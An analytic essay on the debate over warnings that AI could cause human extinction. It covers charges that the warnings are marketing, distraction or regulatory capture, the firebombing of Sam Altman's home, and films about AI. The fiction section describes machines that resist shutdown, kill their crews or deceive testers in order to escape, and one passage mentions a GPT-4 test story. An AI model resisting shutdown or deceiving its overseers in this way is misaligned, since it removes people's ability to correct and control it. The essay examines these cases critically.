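The Ford Foundation gave Hanna's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. The foundation's grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may reflect their views before the warnings became famous. ChatGPT had probably also raised interest in every cause connected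 with AI. The critics could say that their funding would have grown even faster without the competition, and these grants don't rule that out.

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had complained that hypothetical harms were diverting money and legislators' attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

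The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 fits the charge of distraction better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were best placed to deal with the other harms. That is a fair reason for one summit to specialise, but if every summit gave it, the other harms could be neglected.

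Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of extinction forecasts, had made the distraction argument himself. When Hoes and Gilardi published their results in 2025, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He didn't think experience in policy had supported the argument either, since he had seen campaigners on each side benefit from the other's work even though they were unwilling to cooperate.

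Richards and colleagues' argument is stronger on the content of laws than on how many a government can pass. Restricting the open release of AI models, so that nobody loses control of a dangerous one, could also make AI companies less transparent and help a few of them become monopolies. In this case, preventing extinction conflicts with addressing AI's current problems, and more parliamentary time wouldn't help. Other measures serve both causes. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, August 2023), Brauner and Chan argued that dealing with AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction. Whether the two causes conflict depends on the bill, so a general claim that they compete, or that they never do, isn't much use to a legislator.

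### Huw Price's reply to *Nature*

*Nature*'s editors ended by calling stories about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and contrasting them with serious discussion of actual risks. Price and Connelly (2023) replied within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*. The philosopher Huw Price later developed the argument alone in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). His title is a slogan for the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

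Hospitals follow this rule when they examine everyone with chest pains. Most turn out to be fine, but missing a heart attack is much worse than a wasted examination. Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real risk was about one in 100. Price suggests that the acceptable risk for a danger to everybody should be no higher than that of a commercial flight, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million.

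Multiplying the probability by the number of lives shows why even a very small risk matters. One chance in 10 million of killing eight billion people means an average of 800 deaths, about as many people as a few airliners carry. One chance in a hundred means 80 million. Dismissing the subject therefore requires extreme confidence that the risk is negligible, and Price thinks that *Nature*'s editors couldn't have had the expertise for such confidence. Yet in 2016, according to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*, the journal had defended the "legitimate concerns" of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk after a think tank gave them a mock award for Luddites.

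Richards and colleagues object that this kind of reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. People who followed the wager strictly would spend their whole lives avoiding hell. Price accepts that the rule could be abused in this way if the probabilities were tiny, but replies that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny. Critics say that these estimates are guesses. Price answers that risk managers often have only rough expert judgements to work with, and that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either.

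The rule is a convincing reason to investigate the danger, but a much weaker reason to take drastic action. A panel of scientists costs little if the alarm proves false. A worldwide halt to superintelligence could delay cures for diseases, so a mistaken halt would also lead to deaths, and it needs a stronger justification than a research programme does. Price mostly argues for the research programme, and for a community that studies near and distant risks together. He doesn't show that *Nature*'s editors were wrong about how the warnings affected investment, and a rule about probabilities can't settle that question.

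### Warnings as a sales pitch

Nature's editors thought that doom-laden talk benefited technology firms. By the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly considering trillion-dollar stock market flotations, this had become one of the most common responses to warnings about AI. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the mildest version of the argument. Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". He argues that companies that want to be the most valuable in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could end civilisation. Customers may conclude that such a product can easily handle routine tasks like email. On his account, the warnings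 help sell AI whether or not the speaker intends them to.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the industry more directly. He thinks it has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so that journalists hardly question what they say. He cites a September 2026 interview on the BBC's *Newsnight*, in which Geoffrey Hinton said that a risk of extinction above 10 per cent was "not unreasonable" and the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." The journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, calls such announcements a tried-and-true way to build hype and steer regulation. Bender has joked, in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), that by "AI" companies mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

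Some of the companies' own documents give grounds for this suspicion. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that no law made AI companies publish "system cards", which describe how a model behaved in testing. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model's behaviour but left out the human prompts and interventions that had contributed to it. Yuval Noah Harari and others have since repeated the story. The article suggests that this is better advertising than any the company could buy.

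Serazio studied more than 70 recent television commercials for AI and found that they promised efficiency and help for people starting a business. Other advertisements show AI organising a book club or helping with a eulogy. If executives believed that fear of extinction sold subscriptions, their advertising would probably use it more.

Anthropic used fear of AI in a commercial shown during a World Cup quarter-final in July 2026. The commercial showed a burning house and then a crowd being scanned by facial recognition. A voice asked who would hit the brakes if necessary while a cemetery was on screen. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, reports that the slogan was "There's hope in hard questions" and that Sam Altman's reaction was "i thought this was satire". This is the best evidence for the charge that warnings about AI are marketing, since a commercial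 is plainly marketing. But it promoted Anthropic's conscientiousness more than the power of its product. A firm can profit from fear in that way only if customers believe its rivals are more careless.

### "Fear-based marketing"

Altman had accused Anthropic of something similar in April, when it decided not to release its model Claude Mythos to the public. Anthropic said Mythos was too good at finding security flaws in software, and gave a small group of organisations access so they could find and fix their own flaws first. On the podcast *Core Memory*, Altman called this "fear-based marketing". He compared Anthropic to someone who says he has built a bomb and is about to drop it on you, then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, provided he picks you as a customer. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he also accused some people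 in AI of wanting to keep it in the hands of a small group, and said fear was probably the most effective way to justify this.

The comparison is unfair about the money. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic was giving the participants $100 million in credits for using Mythos and donating another $4 million to open-source security work. Free credits are also a good way to win large customers, so the decision may have been commercially clever as well as cautious. Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate and that companies would have to release some very dangerous models differently. The danger in question was hacking, so even if Anthropic exaggerated it, we would learn little about the risk of extinction.

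Altman is also poorly placed to make the accusation. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* points out that he signed a warning about extinction and asked Congress for regulation, and concludes that the danger seems to become "marketing" when a competitor talks about it. His complaint is still evidence of how the industry sees itself, because the head of one leading AI company evidently believes that fear can help another sell its products.

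### Rules that suit the largest firms

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests. Strict rules can favour large firms because some compliance costs are the same for every firm. A $5 million audit is 0.01 per cent of the income of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half the income of a start-up that earns $10 million. An executive who talks about extinction and calls for licensing may be hoping to keep start-ups out of the market.

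Critics disagree about whether the warnings lead to more regulation or less. *Nature*'s editors thought they weaken arguments for regulation, while critics who allege regulatory capture usually say the warnings produce too much of it. The two criticisms are compatible if companies want strict rules for hypothetical future systems and lenient ones for the products they sell now. Hanna and Bender come close to saying this when they complain that companies talk to governments about theoretical catastrophes to avoid talking about real harms.

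Proposals differ in whether they would favour big companies. The agencies that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed would put most of the burden on the leading companies, and MIRI's proposed worldwide halt would end those companies' most ambitious work. Limits on releasing models openly are a better example of the kind of rule that Richards and colleagues fear could entrench big companies. Companies also disagree about which rules they want. In October 2026, Altman told Politico that a gap remained between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

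### What the speakers stand to lose

Ball calls the extinction story one "imposed by the AI industry itself", but people were telling it long before that industry existed. Wiener was giving warnings by 1960, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Ball mentions, came out the year before OpenAI was founded. Ball could reply that companies can exploit a story they didn't invent, and he does say that the industry has capitalised on a long cultural history, but that is a weaker claim than saying the industry imposed the story.

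Many of the people who give the warnings don't sell AI. Bengio and Russell are professors, Hinton no longer works for Google, and MIRI's researchers want to stop the industry's main project. They all still have interests. Authors want readers, campaign groups need donors, and academics may enjoy media attention. But these are interests in getting attention for a warning, and people who warn about algorithmic bias have them too.

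Resignations are harder to explain as marketing, because the people who resign give up a job at a company that may soon be worth a trillion dollars. Jacob Coxon anticipated the charge when he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." Tenbarge points to reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. That limits what he could have seen, but it hardly suggests that he was helping the company sell anything. His resignation is evidence of what he believes, though it doesn't prove that the executives who stayed are sincere.

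Sceptics sometimes argue that the executives can't be sincere. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) says that if industry leaders who signed the extinction statement think existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. Executives usually reply that they face a prisoner's dilemma, because competitors would carry on without them. This reply serves their interests, since it lets them keep both their business and a reputation for worrying about its risks, but it isn't absurd. It would be stronger if they supported an enforceable agreement that also bound their own companies.

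AI's falling popularity counts against the idea that talk of extinction wins over customers. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) reports that Altman complained on a podcast in August 2026 that the industry had spent years talking about extinction and job losses without explaining the benefits. Polls also show that the public is frightened. Altman has an interest in blaming his rivals' rhetoric, and some people who replied to him online thought the public was rejecting what the companies were doing, however they described it. AI's unpopularity leaves open whether the warnings impress investors. A company the public dislikes can still attract capital, since most people who answer polls are not deciding whether to buy shares in Anthropic.

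### What a speaker's motive can settle

A speaker with bad motives can still be right. A man who sells fire alarms profits from the fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. Anyone can examine the steps in the argument for misalignment, and a flaw in one of them would be there whatever the author's motives. Price similarly advises people who assess risks to expect attacks on the character and motives of anyone who raises an alarm, and to disregard them unless they bear on that person's credibility.

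A speaker's motives sometimes bear on whether the danger is real, because most listeners can't check the argument and have to rely on who is making it. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real. If an executive would give the same warning whether it was real or not, hearing him should leave the listener at 5 per cent. Now suppose that employees are five times as likely to resign in protest if the danger is real as if it isn't. A resignation would then raise the odds from 1:19 to 5:19, or about 21 per cent. The factor of five is invented, and it could be much lower at a company that recruits people who already fear extinction. Discovering that a warning is a sales pitch is a reason to stop counting it as evidence, but not a reason to lower the estimate below where it started.

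The same test applies to people who play down the danger. Agüera y Arcas, one of the writers who compared the danger to an asteroid strike, is a vice-president at Google. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, made the distraction argument in November 2023, when he said that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer problems. Meta was building AI as fast as it could at the time. If commercial interest disqualified a speaker, it would disqualify these allies of the critics as well as Altman and Amodei.

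Motives deserve most attention where outsiders can't check the facts. Readers of GPT-4's system card could not tell that humans had helped the model. Hanna and Bender complain that nobody can test OpenAI's claim that its systems solve problems absent from their training data, because the company won't describe the data. When a company reports frightening behaviour in its own unreleased model, readers can't tell whether it is confessing or boasting until someone without a stake in the company can run the tests.

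## Despair, violence and faster development as possible side effects

A sincere warning about a real danger can still do damage. Critics say that warnings about AI make some people despair, push a few towards violence, and encourage companies and governments to build the technology faster. The critics also fear that a frightened public will let governments take emergency powers.

### Despair

One worry is that people who keep hearing that everyone will probably die may despair, decide that nothing they do matters, and stop trying to prevent it. Companies and governments would then face less pressure to be careful, which would make a disaster more likely.

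In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard", and that survival was "unattainable". It was an April Fools' Day post, but Lawfare reports that his pessimism has not changed since. By dignity he meant improving the odds of survival, however bad they are. On his scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent counts for almost exactly as much as raising it from 1 to 2 per cent, so even work on a nearly hopeless problem is rewarded. He was therefore telling readers to keep working, but anyone who remembers only the slogan will have missed that.

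People can expect a disaster and still think it can be prevented. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 95 per cent without a treaty and 30 per cent with one has a much stronger reason to campaign than someone who puts it at 10 per cent either way. MIRI's estimate assumes that governments do not respond aggressively. A headline that omits this condition makes extinction seem unavoidable, which gives readers a reason to give up instead of a reason to act.

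Some analogies also leave out people's ability to decide what happens with AI. People who worry about AI sometimes compare humanity to Native Americans meeting European settlers, to show that fear of a powerful newcomer can be justified. Critics of defeatist language reply that Native peoples had no say in what the settlers intended, whereas people are building AI and can still decide whether and how to build it. Stuart Russell's comparison of humanity to gorillas has the same weakness, since the gorillas had no say either.

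Campaigners reply that fear makes people act. PauseAI says that people who are "genuinely afraid for their future" look for something to do, and that it gives them something peaceful to do. Its volunteers, like MIRI's staff, show that pessimists can be energetic. But people who heard the same warnings and gave up don't join campaigns, so looking only at campaigns misses them. Research on fear appeals suggests that both reactions occur, and that a credible remedy makes action more likely.

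There is little direct evidence on how much distress the warnings cause. Pollsters ask whether people are concerned, whereas a doctor would ask whether the worry keeps them awake, affects their work or has stopped them planning for the future. Some Americans who say they are very concerned about human survival may be suffering badly, and others may not have thought about it again. A speaker in the trailer for *The AI Doc* says he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. That sounds like distress, but it has not stopped them working on the problem.

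A warning can be right to give even if it causes distress, as when a doctor delivers a bad diagnosis. Passivity is a bigger problem for campaigners because it defeats the purpose of the warning.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It hit a gate and started a small fire, which security staff put out, but injured nobody, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026). Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Prosecutors say he had threatened to burn the building down and was carrying a document about humanity's "impending extinction" that named AI executives as targets.

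In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that the state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, and that he also faces federal charges. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger from AI. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), she said after a hearing on 8 July that he had acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

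People began to assign blame within days. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Others pointed out that AI executives had often predicted disaster themselves, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Altman asked everyone to tone down their rhetoric and tactics, but also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". He suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker might have played a part.

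Early reports made the violence look more like a pattern than it was. Two days after the attack, a local newspaper reported an apparent second attack on Altman's home, and police arrested two people. The blogger Zvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying the second incident had nothing to do with Altman. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) treated both incidents as attacks, but found no clear trend of AI-related violence up to that point.

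Hostility to AI can also turn violent without any fear of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. The councillor found a note reading "No data centers". A Princeton research group counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres.

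### Does apocalyptic talk make violence more likely?

Abrams (2026) makes the fullest argument that apocalyptic rhetoric about AI can contribute to violence, in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. She argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts, because ordinary moral rules no longer seem to apply. She cites the Islamic State, white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with bombs in a campaign against industrial society. She adds that Moreno-Gama had said on a podcast before the attack that AI would probably end the human race. She recommends that AI leaders stay open about the risks but base what they say "on facts and not fear".

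Kaczynski is the closest of these parallels, since he attacked people to stop technology. The Islamic State and the white supremacists welcomed the upheaval they predicted, while people who warn about AI want to prevent the disaster they predict. Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. But none of the dead, who included a landlord and a border patrol agent, was building AI, so it is hard to say what part fear of AI played in the deaths.

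Another weakness of all these cases is that Abrams chose them because they ended in violence. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said "we are living in the end times". That is roughly 100 million adults, almost none of whom attack anyone.

This doesn't show that the rhetoric is harmless, since it could still push a very small number of people to violence. Suppose that one in 50 million of those adults would turn violent without apocalyptic talk, and that such talk raises this to one in 10 million. The number of attackers would rise from two to ten. No survey could detect the difference, yet the talk would account for eight of the ten attackers. A single case can't settle whether anything like this is happening. An attacker's mental illness doesn't rule it out either, since the illness may explain why he acted while the public debate explains whom he chose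 to attack.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and critic of the movement, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose" even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to them, so dismissing people who fear AI could also be dangerous. His example is as selective as Abrams's, since many people who are ignored stay peaceful.

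Abrams's remedy would also leave in place the most dangerous idea, that AI will probably end the human race. Even if a scientist says this calmly, a listener could use it to justify harm, reasoning that one life counts for little against eight billion.

Campaigners have several answers to the argument that the stakes justify violence. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote after the attack that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones". If he means only that violence is unlikely to work, this doesn't answer the argument, because by a crude expected-value calculation even a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people is worth 8,000 lives. The better argument is that violence would make extinction more likely. Killing an executive would not stop his company or its competitors, and it would discredit the people asking for a worldwide agreement, which MIRI says is the only thing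 that would work. Zvi also argues that violence would be morally wrong even if it were effective.

Some of the movement's opponents reject both answers. Zvi collected posts claiming that anyone who really expected extinction would use violence, so those who condemn violence must be cowards or liars. This is a bad argument, because believing in a danger doesn't commit anybody to a response that is immoral and would make things worse. It is also reckless, because frightened people might hurt someone to prove they are sincere. AI's supporters have made threats as well. Gary Marcus said an investor had called for violence against him.

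### Rules on non-violence

The main campaign groups condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute's president called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" (*FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had posted 34 messages, held no role and attended no events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one that they found ambiguous. After the attack they banned him and began deleting his messages, then stopped when they realised that investigators might need them.

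The groups differ on which protest tactics they accept. PauseAI prohibits violence, and Holly Elmore, who runs its separate American organisation, also rejects any protest that breaks the law. She told Goldman that she had expelled two men for wanting to use civil disobedience, and they went on to found Stop AI. Stop AI's members have accepted arrest for blocking or entering company premises, but the group says that it has always been non-violent. Moreno-Gama had also joined Stop AI's forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it would, and he posted nothing more.

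A group's rule against violence doesn't bind people who leave the group. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers reported to police that one of Stop AI's founders was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of the group's leaders in a dispute where he reportedly suggested giving up non-violence. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year.

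PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements there would be more "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise wants to give people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but the man accused of the attack had found both groups, and neither held his interest. His case doesn't disprove their theory, just as his reading about extinction doesn't prove Abrams's. Agustín Covarrubias, whose organisation Kairos recruits people to work on AI risk, thinks it unfair to blame the movement but wants it to work actively against radicalisation.

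MIRI has responded by explaining what kind of force it supports. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky accepts that MIRI's proposed treaty on AI chips would rest on force, but he distinguishes lawful force, which people can predict and avoid, from "individual outbursts of violence". The distinction is sound, and police and courts depend on it.

Zvi suggests that speakers should feel free to say that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, if they believe it, but should stop calling people at AI companies murderers or saying that they brought an attack on themselves. He would let speakers describe cause and effect as starkly as the evidence seems to warrant, but have them be much more careful about personal blame. This rule is easier to apply than Abrams's advice to avoid fear, and it fits the allegations in this case, which include a list of names. The drawback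 is that people are less likely to become angry enough to protest if nobody is blamed, though campaigners can partly offset this by criticising what companies do and what the law allows.

### Did the warnings speed up AI?

People who are warned that AI could end humanity also hear that it could be extraordinarily powerful. Some may decide to build it before someone less careful does, to invest in it, or to make sure their country gets it first.

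Statements by the founders of leading AI companies show that warnings about AI sped up its development, at least on a small scale. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind raise money when few investors took the idea seriously, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but other evidence supports his claim. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Shane Legg, one of those founders, already regarded AI as a danger to human survival.

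OpenAI and Anthropic both gave fear of AI, or of AI in the wrong hands, as a reason for starting another company to develop it. OpenAI began partly as a response to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, largely over safety. Anthropic says it builds advanced systems because, if they are coming anyway, companies that care about safety should be among the leaders.

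Any estimate of how much the warnings sped up AI is conjecture. Google was already investing heavily in AI, faster chips were making larger systems possible, and ChatGPT's success gave investors a commercial reason to pay for more. Meta spent huge sums on AI while its chief scientist dismissed the danger. The warnings may have changed who leads the field more than how fast it moves. They also drew people into safety research who might otherwise have worked on something else.

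Most of this recruiting happened among a small circle of technologists and rich investors, years before the public took any interest. Voters who watch a video about superintelligence can't start a rival to OpenAI, but they can put pressure on legislators. The early history is therefore a stronger argument against warning ambitious engineers than against warning the public.

Governments are a more serious concern, because they can act on what the public hears. In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it encourages rivals to neglect safety and see each other as enemies, and so may start the race it describes. They recommended presenting AI as a matter for cooperation. They were reasoning about likely effects and did not measure how such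 talk had changed any government's policy.

It also concerns talk of winning, whereas MIRI's message is that nobody can win. The danger is that some people will accept only half of the message. A minister who believes that superintelligence would be immensely powerful but not that it would be uncontrollable has a stronger reason to race than one who has heard nothing. President Trump already wanted to win the AI race, so the warnings of September 2026 probably didn't give him the idea, but they didn't change his mind. Speakers can reduce this risk by explaining why control would fail before they describe what the technology could do.

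### Emergency powers

New Humanist warns that fear may also lead democracies to suspend freedoms and adopt emergency powers, and that people may see the damage only after the fear has faded. Thiel was among the first to argue that fear could lead to harmful overregulation of AI. He has invested in several AI companies, which gives him an interest in saying so.

The magazine New Humanist wants AI laws that legislators debate in public and that are open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. It finds that the European Union's AI Act does well by most of these standards, since elected representatives voted for it and it concentrates on high-risk uses. But the Act has no clause that would make it expire unless legislators renewed it. The magazine is more concerned about the British and American institutes that test advanced AI models, because neither was created by an act of parliament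 or Congress, and critics say they don't explain why they study some risks and not others. However, their findings are only recommendations.

The objection is stronger against a worldwide halt. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2023 essay for *Time* that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. A critic in an online discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected that this would permit attacks on countries that had never signed the treaty, which goes well beyond enforcing an agreement among its members. Yudkowsky argues in defence that lawful force is predictable and avoidable, but this argument works less well for a country that has not agreed to the law.

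So far, AI warnings have led to much weaker measures than critics of emergency powers fear. California's governor vetoed even the mild SB 1047. But emergency laws usually follow a shock, and legislators who have to write one in a week will use whatever draft is available. This is a reason to debate the limits of such powers beforehand. For example, a monitoring agency could have authority over only the largest collections of AI chips, and courts could review its decisions.

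Making a halt reversible is harder. If nobody could repeal it, people would be stuck with it even if the danger turned out to be imaginary, but a halt that expired after five years would protect them from superintelligence for only that long. Regular votes on renewal would be a reasonable compromise, although a country that let its halt lapse could endanger all the others. People who warn about existential risk have their own reason to care about reversibility, because a tyranny that nobody could remove would also be a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future.

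## What films and novels have taught audiences about AI

Most people who hear a scientist warn about AI have already seen a machine turn on its makers in fiction, usually in a film. Films make the danger easier to picture, but they seldom show the one described in the misalignment argument.

### How a story changes belief

Psychologists call absorption in a story "narrative transportation". Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, describe it as a state in which attention, feelings and mental images all focus on the story. They suggest it could change beliefs in several ways: absorbed readers are less inclined to argue with what the story implies, the events feel a little like personal experience, and readers who grow fond of a character may give more weight to what that character thinks or goes through.

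In one experiment, Green and Brock gave 69 students a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. The students rated how absorbed they were, then went back and circled any "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed readers circled an average of 4.13 false notes, compared with 10.52 for the less absorbed readers.

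This fits the idea that absorption reduces counter-argument, but the effect could also run the other way, since a reader who keeps noticing false notes will find it hard to get absorbed. Green and Brock had tried to control absorption by telling some students to imagine themselves as the girl's sister and others to look for difficult words. The instructions made little difference, and some of the students looking for words said they had got caught up in the story and couldn't do the task. A later experiment with 258 people and a different story is better evidence, because the instructions did reduce absorption, and readers' beliefs moved away from the story's.

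Knowing that a story is invented seems to do little to stop it from influencing people's beliefs. Green and Brock told some readers that a story about a murder was a newspaper report and others that it was fiction, and this generally made no difference to their beliefs. In an experiment with 97 students, about a third could not correctly say afterwards which they had been told.

Readers in that experiment who were more absorbed also thought fatal stabbings were more common, as the availability heuristic predicts for a vivid example. The difference was small. They scored 11.35, against 10.26 for less absorbed readers, on two combined questions with eight possible answers each. People can also draw on news reports when they think about murder, but nobody remembers an AI takeover, so nearly all their examples of one come from films.

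In *Narrative Transportation* (2024), Green and Appel review later research and conclude more cautiously that stories change people "at least temporarily". They add that people may turn critical when a story contradicts their own experience. Few people who saw *The Terminator* in 1984 had ever had a conversation with a machine, but someone watching it today may use a polite chatbot every day. Whether this makes the film less persuasive is unknown. The 2021 survey experiment that showed people pictures of menacing film AIs found no effect on their support for AI, but a picture is much less absorbing than a film, and most participants had probably already seen the films.

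### Five famous machines

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a play that Karel Čapek wrote in 1920. A factory sells artificial workers all over the world, and they rebel and kill every human but one. The play shows why people would build something so dangerous and keep selling it. The workers are cheap, customers want them and governments give them weapons. But the workers revolt because they have become more like people and resent their masters, whereas a misaligned AI system could harm people without resenting them.

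HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), comes closest to the misalignment argument. It has no body apart from the ship. When it learns that two astronauts plan to disconnect it, it kills all but one of the crew, because it puts the mission first. A scientist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) called this "an error of specification from a software standpoint". The film is less accurate when the last astronaut climbs into HAL's memory room and unplugs it piece by piece, which a superintelligence would have foreseen. Because HAL says it is afraid, viewers may remember it as going mad, although it was pursuing the goal its makers gave it.

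In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war to get rid of humanity. The 1991 sequel explains that its operators had tried to switch it off, which fairly illustrates why a system with almost any goal might resist shutdown. But the sequel also traces the trouble to Skynet becoming self-aware, which implies that AI is safe until it becomes conscious. The survivors fight metal skeletons with guns, and they are winning, so Skynet sends a killer back in time. According to MIRI, there would be no such war, because people would have no chance of winning.

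In *The Matrix* (1999), machines have defeated humanity and keep people asleep in pods, feeding them a simulated world. The film conveys that a more intelligent system might deceive people completely and treat them as raw material. However, its machines keep people alive because they use human bodies as a source of power. A superintelligence would have better ways to generate power, so it would not have this reason.

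*Ex Machina* (2014) shows the difficulty of testing an AI better than the other four. A young programmer is asked to judge whether Ava, a robot with a woman's face, has a mind. Ava works out what he wants to see, gets his help to escape, and leaves him locked in the building. That looks more like indifference than malice. But Ava is also a prisoner with good reasons to leave, so an audience may take the robot's side and see a story about a cruel employer. The film also ends with one robot disappearing into a crowd, which is far smaller in scale than human extinction.

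Film-makers have good reasons for these distortions. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) points out that film and television need bodies, and that the simplest way to put a machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it. Stories also need conflict. If an AI wiped people out as a side effect of some other project, before anyone noticed, there would be no hero and little plot. Studios prefer to fund films that resemble earlier successes, which helps explain the many sequels to *The Terminator*.

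Fiction on the page can depict an AI without an actor to play it. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, people depend on a vast system that runs everything for them until it fails. This is closer to the slow accumulation of damage that Kasirzadeh describes than to a takeover. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AIs govern a society. Far more people will recognise the Terminator than Forster's story or Banks's novels.

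### Four hopes and four fears

Stories about AI have taught people to expect more than an uprising. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge examined 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. The hope of a life without work, for example, is paired with the fear of being useless. In their view, control separates each hope from its fear. An army of intelligent weapons, for instance, makes its owners feel safe only as long as it obeys them.

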